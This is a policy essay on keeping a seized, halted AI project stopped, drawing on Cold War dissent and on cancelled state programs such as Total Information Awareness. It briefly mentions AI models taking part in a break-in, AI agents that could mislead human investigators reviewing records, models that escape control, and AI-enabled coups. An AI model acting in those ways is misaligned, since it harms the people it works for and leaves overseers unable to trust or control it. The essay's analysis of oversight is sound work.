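The law professor Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI worsens the old problem of government secrecy. The first box is classification, which keeps the public from seeing what security agencies do. The second is the AI itself, whose reasoning even the agencies may not be able to follow. A legislator with every clearance can ask why an official made a decision, but the official may not be able to explain why the system recommended it.

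In the Hugging Face investigation, the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to let AI agents read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes, sometimes accepted the attackers' version of events, and could have misled the investigators without anyone noticing. An inspector general in a secret project would face the same difficulty and might be allowed to use only the project's own models. METR at least published its doubts, so others could judge how much to trust the result.

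Deeks also argues in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that technology companies can act as a check on secret government, because they know things the public doesn't and have their own interests. Anthropic did this when it refused the Pentagon's terms and took the dispute to court. A takeover would remove that check at the company involved, because its managers would then work for the officials they were supposed to restrain.

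The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that a democracy can keep current secrets and still hold its leaders to account, provided that strong institutions can expose abuses afterwards. Leaders who expect exposure behave better in the meantime. This deterrent would be weaker if disclosure came too late, because an official who thought AI would transform the world within two years would have little reason to fear a report due in ten.

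If the project had really halted, officials would also have less to keep secret. They would still need to guard its weights, but they could publish how much electricity its data centers used and when its last training run ended, since neither would help anyone build a model. Voters could use that information to check whether the project was still halted. If officials classified it too, even people who supported the seizure would have reason to suspect that work had resumed.

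## Whether scientists inside a state program can slow it

If officials secretly restarted a seized AI project, its researchers would be the first to know. The critics argue, as part of premise 6, that the researchers' objections would not stop the work. Scientists have objected to state weapons programs many times since 1944, and the programs nearly always continued.

### Four ways to object

A scientist who opposes a program can refuse to join, advise officials against it in private, sign a petition, or resign.

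| Act | When it can delay a program | How officials can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Someone with the power to stop the work hears it and is open to persuasion | Find advisers who disagree |
| Collective petition | It reaches such a person, and the program needs the signers | Keep it from the person who decides |
| Resignation | The person is hard to replace, or many colleagues follow | Hire a replacement and keep the reason quiet |
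| Refusal to join | Nearly everyone with the necessary skills refuses | Hire the few who accept |

Suppose a program has 200 posts and 1,000 people are qualified to fill them. If 700 refuse, the program can still fill every post. Each refusal beyond 800 leaves one post empty. Resignations slow the program sooner, because a replacement needs time to learn the work.

### Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

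The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that when he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could refute it because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

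The project continued without Rotblat. He was one physicist among many, and colleagues who might have followed his example did not know about it. From conversations before and after he left, he concluded that most of those who shared his doubts had stayed because of scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no such doubts.

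By June 1945, the Carnegie Endowment notes, work at the project's Chicago laboratory had slowed while Los Alamos raced to finish the bomb, so the Chicago scientists had more time to think. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which had seven signatories, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before using it on Japan. It also answered the worry that Congress would want a return on its money, arguing that Americans had accepted large stocks of unused poison gas and so could accept an unused bomb.

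James Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". Arthur Compton had attached a note that criticized the signatories for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. On June 16, the government's panel of physicists, which included Compton, endorsed military use.

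Szilard then petitioned Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed with Szilard, and 20 of the 70 held junior posts or were research assistants. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, by Gest, who had signed one version at Oak Ridge, counts about 152 signatures on three versions, or roughly one for every 800 people who worked on the project at its peak. Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, where a refusal to work would have mattered most.

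Szilard gave the papers to Compton, who passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed them to Groves. They reached Stimson's office on August 1, five days before Hiroshima, and his assistant put them in the secret file. Truman never saw them. The War Department later explained in a memo that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that scientists had been able to express their views through the panel. So officials used the approved channel for scientific advice as a reason to ignore the petition.

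Nichols also sent Groves the results of a poll of the Chicago scientists. Fifteen percent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way, and 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Nichols added the two figures and reported that the scientists generally supported the existing plans. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* counted the same 46 percent among the 72 percent who wanted a demonstration before full use.

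The Army kept the petition secret until 1958. An officer told Szilard that readers might otherwise conclude that dissension had slowed the work, though nothing suggests that it had. Neither the Franck Report nor the petition asked the government to stop building bombs, so even if both had fully succeeded, they would have delayed only the bombs' use.

### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a better test, because the government's most senior scientific advisers opposed the program itself and the president received their advice. In October 1949, a few weeks after news of the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee unanimously said no, although it thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory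 Committee, 1949). Six of the eight members present wrote that the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it.

Other scientists, including Teller and Ernest Lawrence, lobbied for the bomb. So did Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission, who took his case directly to the president in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes the dispute as brief, intense and highly secret. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but until it did, members could not seek voters' support.

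Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced on January 31 that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The same day, he told the commission's chairman to release no further official information without his approval. The committee's advice had delayed the decision by three months at most, and theoretical research continued in the meantime. The program was held up for longer by the lack of a workable design, which nobody had until early 1951. The first test, in November 1952, was about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb.

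Some opponents of the hydrogen bomb ended up helping to develop it. Fermi, who had called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", did calculations for it at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. Hans Bethe, who had turned down Teller's invitation to join, changed his mind after the Korean War began. The committee had also recommended producing more nuclear material and testing a bomb that used a little fusion fuel, and both were useful to the program it opposed.

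The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. At his hearing the next spring, the government's lawyer read him the 1949 statement that the weapon should never be produced. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer agreed that the statement had opposed the program itself, not just a crash effort. In June 1954 the commission, which Strauss now chaired, voted four to one against restoring the clearance. The majority said it based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his views on the bomb. But the government published the transcript, and any adviser who read it could see that an unwelcome recommendation might come up in a security hearing years later.

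### The Göttingen declaration and Sakharov

On April 12, 1957, 18 West German physicists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, declared in Göttingen that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had just compared small nuclear weapons to artillery, and his defense minister wanted them for the army. Adenauer's party won an absolute majority that September. In March 1958, parliament voted to give the army weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, though the warheads remained in American custody.

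West Germany never built a bomb of its own, but the physicists who signed the declaration had no program to stop. The government had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. It did secretly agree to develop them with France and Italy, but Charles de Gaulle ended that plan in 1958. The declaration may have made the 1954 promise harder to break.

Andrei Sakharov was much harder to replace, since he was a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In 1958 he published an estimate that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. That year Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb program, tried to persuade Nikita Khrushchev not to hold further tests, but failed. In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists that testing would resume. Sakharov passed him a note of protest, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front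 of the guests at dinner. Sakharov went back to work, and on October 30 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons that he had helped to design.

In 1962 Sakharov urged the minister in charge of the bomb program to revive a proposed ban on all tests except those underground, and a treaty imposed such a ban the following year. He was proud of his part in it, but Eisenhower had proposed a similar ban in 1959, so it is hard to tell how much Sakharov influenced the treaty. Testing moved underground and weapons development continued. In 1968, after one of his essays appeared abroad, officials removed him from secret work.

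### Missile defense and Project Maven

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting pledges to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's program to shoot down nuclear missiles. About 6,500 academic scientists and engineers signed, including more than half of the faculty in the country's 20 leading physics departments. The program got its research from companies, government laboratories and the academics who hadn't signed. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software expert, resigned from one of its advisory panels and published his reasons for thinking that nobody could write reliable software for such a system. The program continued until 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Congress regularly gave Reagan less money for it than he asked for, perhaps partly because of the scientists' public criticism.

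Google's staff ended their company's part in a military project. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI to identify objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a protest letter, and around a dozen resigned. On June 1 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. The signers worked for a company that had to compete for engineers and customers, and they could talk to newspapers.

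The Pentagon took the work to other companies, including Palantir, which won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024. The next year Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In early 2026 Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter against military demands on AI companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". It also says both companies were by then reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had refused.

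### Where scientists got their way

Scientists have done better when they could take their case to the public or to Congress. In the autumn of 1945, veterans of the bomb project lobbied against a bill that would have left the military with a large role in atomic energy. In 1946 Congress instead created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists had changed who ran the program, but within a few years the commission was building far more bombs than the Army had.

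Opposition to atmospheric testing also grew among the public, including parents worried about radioactive fallout in milk. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and researchers in St. Louis collected children's teeth to measure fallout. The 1963 treaty ended most atmospheric tests, though the Cuban missile crisis probably did more than the scientists to bring the governments to an agreement.

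Scientists came closest to defeating a whole program in the fight over Sentinel, an American missile-defense system. In late 1968, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, told residents that the Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. Protests spread to other cities, and in March 1969 President Nixon moved the planned sites away from them. That August the Senate split evenly over the revised system, which survived by a single vote. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union severely limited the system, and the Army closed its only completed site in 1976. The Argonne scientists worked at a government-owned laboratory, but they did not work on Sentinel, and the Army could not keep its proposed sites secret.

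Private advice has occasionally worked too. Before Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent papers against them to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who had become national security adviser. The program had few powerful defenders, since many military officers saw little use for the weapons. There may be other successes like this that remain unknown, because an adviser who talks an official out of a program early leaves little for historians to study. Scientists therefore probably have more influence than the well-known protests suggest.

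### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, AI company employees published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signature list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200.

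The signers are much more senior than Szilard's were. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist among them. Altman told reporters that OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

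The letter was hardly a revolt, and nobody promised to stop working if the government did nothing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that it asks for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now, which let people with very different views sign. One signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

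OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed security incidents, and there is no good evidence that the letter caused them. The government has since opened its AI dialogue with China, but it does not seem to have announced the kind of effort the signers requested.

### What a takeover would change

A takeover would make a letter like this much harder to organize. The signers came from competing companies and could read each other's names and comments on a public website. In a secret project, researchers in one compartment might not know who worked in another, and a list of the project's staff could be secret. Nearly a quarter of the signers on the first day withheld their names even though they risked only their jobs.

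The penalties for speaking would also grow. In an earlier letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements already kept them from warning the public. On a state project, disclosing defense secrets could bring ten years in prison. Cleared staff often have to submit their writing for review even after they leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

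Officials could also remove a critic without firing anyone, by withdrawing the clearance the job requires. Courts have rarely questioned such decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Official channels for dissent might protect some researchers, but others might not risk using them, knowing that Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb.

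Many researchers stay at AI companies partly for shares they have not yet received. A confiscation would make those shares worthless, which would remove one reason to stay. But a researcher who leaves a private company can strengthen a competitor by joining it, and if the government had taken over every American frontier company, there would be no domestic competitor to join. Foreign researchers whose visas depended on the project would normally have 60 days after leaving to find another sponsor.

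Resignations can also weaken opposition inside the program. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers object to restarting a halted project. If 20 of them resign in protest, objectors fall from 30 percent of the staff to 12.5 percent (10 of 80). This makes the restart easier unless the 20 were essential to it or can explain publicly why they left.

### When AI does the research

Researchers who refuse to work have less leverage when AI systems can do research. When AI does most of the work, losing even half the researchers delays a project by only a few weeks a year, as the earlier calculation showed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument about seizures of power. Leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could let them do without most of those people.

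Some people would still be hard to replace, such as those who keep the data centers running, hold the encryption keys or can tell when the AI researchers have made a mistake. If a project needed only 50 such people, they could stop it by refusing to work, which would be far easier to organize than a strike of thousands. But officials could also more easily choose 50 people who were unlikely to refuse.

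An AI system might also refuse. The Pentagon has already worried that Claude would refuse during military operations. But officials who wanted the work to continue would probably treat a refusal as a fault and retrain the model or use another one. They could reasonably argue that a system that decides for itself which orders to follow is part of what people fear about losing control of AI.

Staff can still reveal what a project is doing after it no longer needs their labor. If the government had announced a halt, one employee with proof that training had resumed could do more damage to the project than a hundred resignations, because the proof would show that officials had broken a public promise. That employee could be easy to replace and act alone, but would need to reach a judge, a legislator or a reporter before losing access to the proof.

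## State technology programs that were cancelled, and why they could be

Governments have ended large technology programs of their own, including some that worked. These cases cast doubt on the rest of the critics' sixth premise, that the ordinary ways of cancelling a government program would not stop a state-run AI project either. The table compares six of these programs, with costs not adjusted for inflation.

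| Program and year it ended | Public money spent | State of completion | Who ended it | Main stated reason | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear-powered aircraft, 1961 | $1.04 billion | Engines tested on the ground, no aircraft built | President Kennedy | A useful aircraft was still remote | Reactor research continued for spacecraft |
| US offensive biological weapons, 1969 | Estimates vary | Weapons in stock | President Nixon | Effects were unpredictable | Stockpile destroyed, defensive research kept |
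| US supersonic transport, 1971 | About $1 billion | Two unfinished prototypes | Congress, against Nixon's wishes | Cost, noise and pollution | NASA continued smaller studies |
| Superconducting Super Collider, 1993 | $2 billion | One fifth built | Congress, against President Clinton's wishes | Cost and the budget deficit | Site closed, physicists joined a European project |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons, 1990 | $250 million | Six bombs and part of a seventh | President de Klerk | Reduced threats | Bombs dismantled, uranium kept |
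| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | $317 million, including older projects | Prototype in testing | Congress | Privacy | Partly closed, partly moved to other agencies |

### Who made the decision

In all six cases, the decision to cancel came from outside the office that ran the program. Presidents ended three and Congress ended the other three.

The Pentagon cut back the nuclear aircraft program during the 1950s but did not end it. According to the Air Force Materiel Command, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson abruptly cancelled a planned flight test in a B-36 bomber in 1953. Officials dropped a planned nuclear-powered weapon system in 1956, but General Electric kept developing the engine as an experiment. *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the goals kept shifting between research and a rush to build a weapon. The Atomic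 Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor, once waited more than two years for a major decision from the Pentagon. Without a fixed goal, managers could change the program's aim after each disappointment, which may help explain why it lasted 15 years.

People who have just taken office can end a program without admitting that they were wrong to start it. Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft program about two months after taking office. Nixon renounced biological weapons in his first year, and F. W. de Klerk closed South Africa's enrichment plant less than six months after he became president. In October 1993, 81 of the 113 first-term House members who voted on the Superconducting Super Collider opposed it, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993).

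Congress took two years to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge underground machine in Texas for smashing protons together. The House voted to end it in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In June 1993 the House voted to end it again, 280 to 150, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). Senior legislators who supported the collider then restored all of its funding in the bill, and the House rejected their version in October. Clinton signed the termination but called it "a serious loss" to science, according to Deseret News' *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (1993). Legislators could keep voting on the project because it was public and needed new money every year.

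### Sunk costs, failure and success

The nuclear aircraft was cancelled even though it had cost more than half as much as the wartime atomic bomb project, before adjusting for inflation. Kennedy said a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect, while General Electric blamed the lack of a definite military requirement. Both explanations are plausible, and they support each other, since the Air Force had little reason to insist on an aircraft it might not get for many years.

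Legislators who opposed the collider could point to the money that cancelling it would save. Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives* reported that about $2 billion of a projected $11 billion had been spent, so more than four fifths of the cost lay ahead. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had less than a third of its cost ahead of it by the time of Goudsmit's report on Germany. The collider's estimated price had also risen from a little over $4 billion, and critics complained that foreign governments were paying very little of it. Few opponents thought the science was bad. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition, called it good science that the country could not afford.

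Boeing was developing the supersonic transport, an airliner, mostly with public money. Opponents objected to its sonic booms, its possible damage to the ozone layer and the use of taxes to build a commercial product. The Senate voted 51 to 46 against it in March 1971. The House tried to revive it in May, but two months of dispersing staff and closing contracts had made the program more expensive to resume. Boeing's chairman said that restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused.

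The American biological weapons program and South Africa's nuclear bombs are better evidence about cancelling a project that works. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the American program had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years when Nixon ended it. Both countries had already paid most of the cost of developing their weapons, so neither president could justify stopping mainly by the savings.

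### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

In the spring of 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says that the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary. The foundation exists to honor Nixon, and its account overstates the agreement, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive capability. But Laird supported renunciation, so Nixon did not have to overrule his whole defense department.

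On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins, poisons that living things produce. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. His advisers also reasoned that a cheap weapon able to kill whole populations would help poor countries more than a nuclear power, so Americans would be safer if nobody developed one further.

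The United States destroyed almost all of its biological weapons stockpile over the next three years, although the Soviet Union did not believe that the program had ended. In 1975, a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory, against Nixon's order. This tiny remnant was enough to kill thousands of people, and it was easy to hide in a freezer.

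### Rivals and vanished threats

Most of these programs ended while a rival was still at work or a threat remained. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was testing a nuclear-powered bomber. American supporters demanded a faster program, but Kennedy later cancelled the American bomber project. The British-French Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner had both flown by the time Congress ended the American supersonic airliner program. Congress closed Total Information Awareness two years after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

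The United States could cancel these programs because it could tolerate a rival's success. A Soviet nuclear-powered bomber would have added little to a nuclear threat that already included missiles, and a successful Concorde would have taken some sales from Boeing. If Nixon was wrong about Soviet germ weapons, he still had nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

South Africa's nuclear weapons program is the clearest case of a program cancelled after the threat behind it faded. De Klerk later said, in Gulf News' *South Africa*, that his country had decided to build bombs because of Soviet influence in the region, and that Cuban troops in Angola had strengthened the case for a deterrent. A December 1988 agreement provided for the Cubans to leave. When de Klerk disclosed the program in March 1993, he said South Africa had decided to dismantle it because regional threats had diminished, as CIA's *South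 Africa* (1993) reported the next day.

Many people suspect that de Klerk also wanted to keep the bombs from a future government led by the African National Congress (ANC), the main opponent of white rule. The National Interest's *The Story of How South Africa Voluntarily Gave Up Its Nuclear Weapons* reports that de Klerk denies this, but adds that his security officials probably did not all share his reasoning. The timing is consistent with both motives. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the enrichment plant closed on February 1, 1990. De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC the next day, but the military threat had also just receded.

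*The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) draws on dozens of interviews and considers organizational politics and international pressure as well as security. South Africa's leaders wanted to end their diplomatic isolation, and de Klerk called the bombs an obstacle to the country's foreign relations, so his government stood to gain diplomatically from giving them up.

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret and invited inspectors to check afterwards. Stumpf, who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, writes that the work was complete before South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, 1991, but the Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the return of the last uranium as late as September 6. International inspectors confirmed in 1993 that the program was over, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. The uranium remained in the country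 under inspection, and the Carnegie Endowment estimated in 2004 that South Africa had about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade material. That was enough to build about six bombs again, at the 50 to 60 kilograms NTI gives for each. A restart was still possible, but the inspections and the destruction of the designs made it slower and easier to detect.

### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a plan to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns in government and commercial records, such as visas, airline tickets and credit card purchases. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up an office for this work in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral known for his role in the Iran-Contra scandal. In *Total Information Awareness Programs*, the Congressional Research Service counted $317 million for the office's projects over three fiscal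 years. Only $10 million of this was for combining the projects into one system, and some of them had begun years earlier.

In September 2003 Congress cut off the money and ordered the office closed immediately. The text in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) is unusually broad, covering any successor program in any federal department as well as the individual components DARPA had developed. But it exempts certain software for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which a classified annex describes. Agencies could use that software only in military operations abroad, or for intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not American citizens.

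Congress also let DARPA continue eight projects under other offices. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead* put their requested budget at $51.2 million, about 30 percent of what the whole effort would have received the next year. Five of the eight dealt with translating and analyzing human language, which raised fewer objections than searching Americans' records.

Two central parts of the Total Information Awareness (TIA) program moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) revealed that the prototype connecting the program's tools became "Basketball" and a project to help analysts anticipate attacks became "Topsail". The company that had been building the prototype told its subcontractors that a new sponsor would let much of the work continue, and one of its employees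 reminded the staff that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion."

The evidence for the move is strong. National Journal relied partly on unnamed sources, but it also found a public Pentagon document that described Basketball in the same words as the original prototype contract. This evidence doesn't fully support the magazine's claim that the program had stopped "in name only". Poindexter had left, several projects had lost their funding, and by early 2006 Topsail was running out of funds too. Congress had also openly allowed some work to continue, though few people outside the intelligence agencies knew what it was.

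In February 2006 Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the effort to close John Poindexter's Total Information Awareness program, asked at a hearing whether intelligence agencies had taken over its projects. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the National Security Agency, offered to answer in closed session.

Congress closed TIA but left a similar program at ARDA alone. ARDA was spending $64 million on its own data-mining research, according to CBS News' *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*, and used some of the same researchers as Poindexter. Secrecy News (2003) observed that an ARDA program of this kind had continued quietly while TIA collapsed, without a polarizing figure like Poindexter to attract opposition.

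The transfer may also have left the work less safe. DARPA had been paying researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory to build a "privacy appliance", which would have hidden people's identities from officials who lacked a court order and recorded every search. Harsha wrote in *Total Information Awareness* (2006) that this research lost its funding while much of the rest went to ARDA. He worked for the Computing Research Association, which had opposed a ban on the research, so he had a reason to emphasize the ban's costs. But National Journal also reported that the privacy protections may have been reduced after the move.

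Moving a cancelled program's work elsewhere does not always defeat the cancellation. The Atomic Energy Commission used facilities and reactor technology from the nuclear aircraft program for its space programs, but it did not build a bomber. After Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, Europe's Large Hadron Collider became the only candidate for a new machine of its type, according to CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled*. The American Physical Society's *October 1993* says that American physicists lobbied successfully for a larger part in it. They continued much the same research abroad, which suited Congress because it had objected mainly to the price. TIA was different because Congress had objected to what its tools could do, and they could do the same things in another agency.

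### Testing the conditions

Five conditions might explain why governments could end these programs: doubtful military value, an available substitute, a threat that had disappeared, a separate budget authority that wanted to stop, and a leader willing to accept the political damage.

| Program | Doubtful military value | Substitute in hand | Vanished threat | Separate budget authority made the decision | Leader bore the cost |
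|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft | Yes | Yes, missiles and ordinary bombers | No | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Supersonic transport | No military purpose | Yes, ordinary airliners | No | Yes | No |
| Super Collider | No military purpose | No | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| South Africa's bombs | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total Information Awareness | Disputed | Partly, ARDA's own research | No | Yes | No |

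Low military value comes closest to explaining all six cancellations, since military leaders did not agree that any of the programs was essential. The National Interest's *The Dream of Nuclear Powered Aircraft Was More Like a Flying Chernobyl* mentions doubts about the future of manned bombers and fear of accidents. South Africa's bombs had no obvious target once the Cubans were leaving. The Pentagon did not plan to use TIA itself, and an assistant defense secretary testified in March 2003 that civilian agencies should operate any finished system.

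Having a substitute made several programs easier to cancel, but it was not necessary. The collider was cancelled even though physicists had no other machine as powerful, and South Africa gave up its bombs without replacing them. Programs could also be cancelled when no threat had disappeared, and the Manhattan Project shows that the end of a threat is not always enough to stop a program.

The last two columns are always opposites because either the head of government or the legislature had to make the decision, so the pattern is little evidence of why programs end. The columns are more useful for showing what each was able to end. Congress ended three weakly defended programs against a president's wishes, none of them weapons, while presidents ended all three weapons programs.

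### Programs that survived

These comparisons have a serious weakness, since the six programs were chosen only because they ended. Programs with the same faults may have survived. Suppose that governments cancel one program in ten, and that 90 percent of cancelled programs have doubtful value, but so do 60 percent of those that continue. A program of doubtful value would then have about a 14 percent chance of cancellation, compared with 10 percent for all programs. Six cases cannot supply the real percentages, and a historian who chose six others might favor a different condition for cancellation.

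The Congress that cancelled the collider kept the space station, although a House proposal to end the station failed by only one vote in June 1993. AIP noted that the station had many of the collider's problems but supported far more jobs, spread over more of the country. A spokesman for the collider said that the project had been large enough to attract attention but too small to have enough defenders.

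President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in 1977, partly because cruise missiles offered a substitute. But the cancellation left a working design and a team that knew how to build it, and flight tests of the prototypes continued. President Reagan revived the program in 1981 and bought 100 of the aircraft.

A separate budget authority can also keep a program alive. Between 1989 and 1992, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney repeatedly tried to end the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Congress kept funding it, and the Marines still fly it. Jim Harper, a privacy activist whom Harsha quotes on TIA, said that groups like his try to stop programs while they are small because large ones are too hard to stop. By that reasoning, a seized AI company would be hard to shut down because it would already be large when it became a government program.

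### How an AI project would compare

The military value of a seized AI project would not be in doubt, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already use frontier models. Officials might still decide that they could not control the next model well enough to use it. Nixon had a similar objection to germ weapons, so his 1969 decision is the most encouraging precedent for a halt. But no American agency had depended on germ weapons for its daily work, and a model that sometimes escapes control may be extremely useful the rest of the time.

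Existing models could partly substitute for new ones, so officials who stopped training would give up less than Nixon did. But the threat from China would probably remain, and officials who expected superintelligence to be decisive could not accept a rival's success the way Congress accepted the Concorde's. An agreement that China also kept would do more to make stopping easier than any budget savings would.

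Congress would have some of the same advantages in cancelling a nationalized AI project that it had in cancelling the collider. Each new frontier model tends to cost much more than the last, so most of the spending would always be still to come. The research staff is small and concentrated in a few places, although data centers, like the space station's contractors, are spread across many states. But a working AI company has chips it has already paid for and customers who pay every month. If the law let the project keep its income, it could continue for some time after Congress stopped funding it, whereas the collider's builders could not dig without an appropriation.

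A project that is mostly software is also easy to move. The collider's tunnel stayed in Texas, but officials could copy an AI project's weights and code to another agency in an afternoon and rename them. Congress banned TIA's successors and components in every department but left an exception that most of the public could not examine. An order to close one AI project could fail in the same way if an intelligence agency were allowed to keep the project's tools.

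A president who seized a company to stop its work would have accepted the political damage at the start. Later presidents could reverse the decision as easily as Reagan revived the B-1, especially if the chips, weights and staff were still together. A new president could also end a project that a predecessor had turned into a race, and might find this easier than the predecessor who had defended it.

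Most of the cancelled programs were late, expensive or of uncertain use, so their opponents could argue that the country would lose little by cancelling them. Officials who seized an AI project because it worked too well could halt it only by giving up something other officials badly wanted. Nixon and de Klerk gave up weapons that worked, but Nixon had a stronger weapon in reserve, and de Klerk's enemies were leaving the region.

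## Receivership and conservatorship as models for winding down an AI lab

A leader who decided to close a seized AI company would need someone to do it and a law that defined the task. The American government has usually taken over private industry to keep production going. President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917 because congestion was holding up war supplies, and the government kept them until March 1920, more than 15 months after the fighting stopped. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt seized aircraft factories, coal mines and dozens of other plants, mostly to end strikes. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike.

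The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize a plant if a labor dispute threatened war production, and required him to return it within 60 days after its output recovered. An official running such a plant succeeded by getting it working again. If Congress applied a law like this to an AI company, the officials in charge could leave only after restarting the work.

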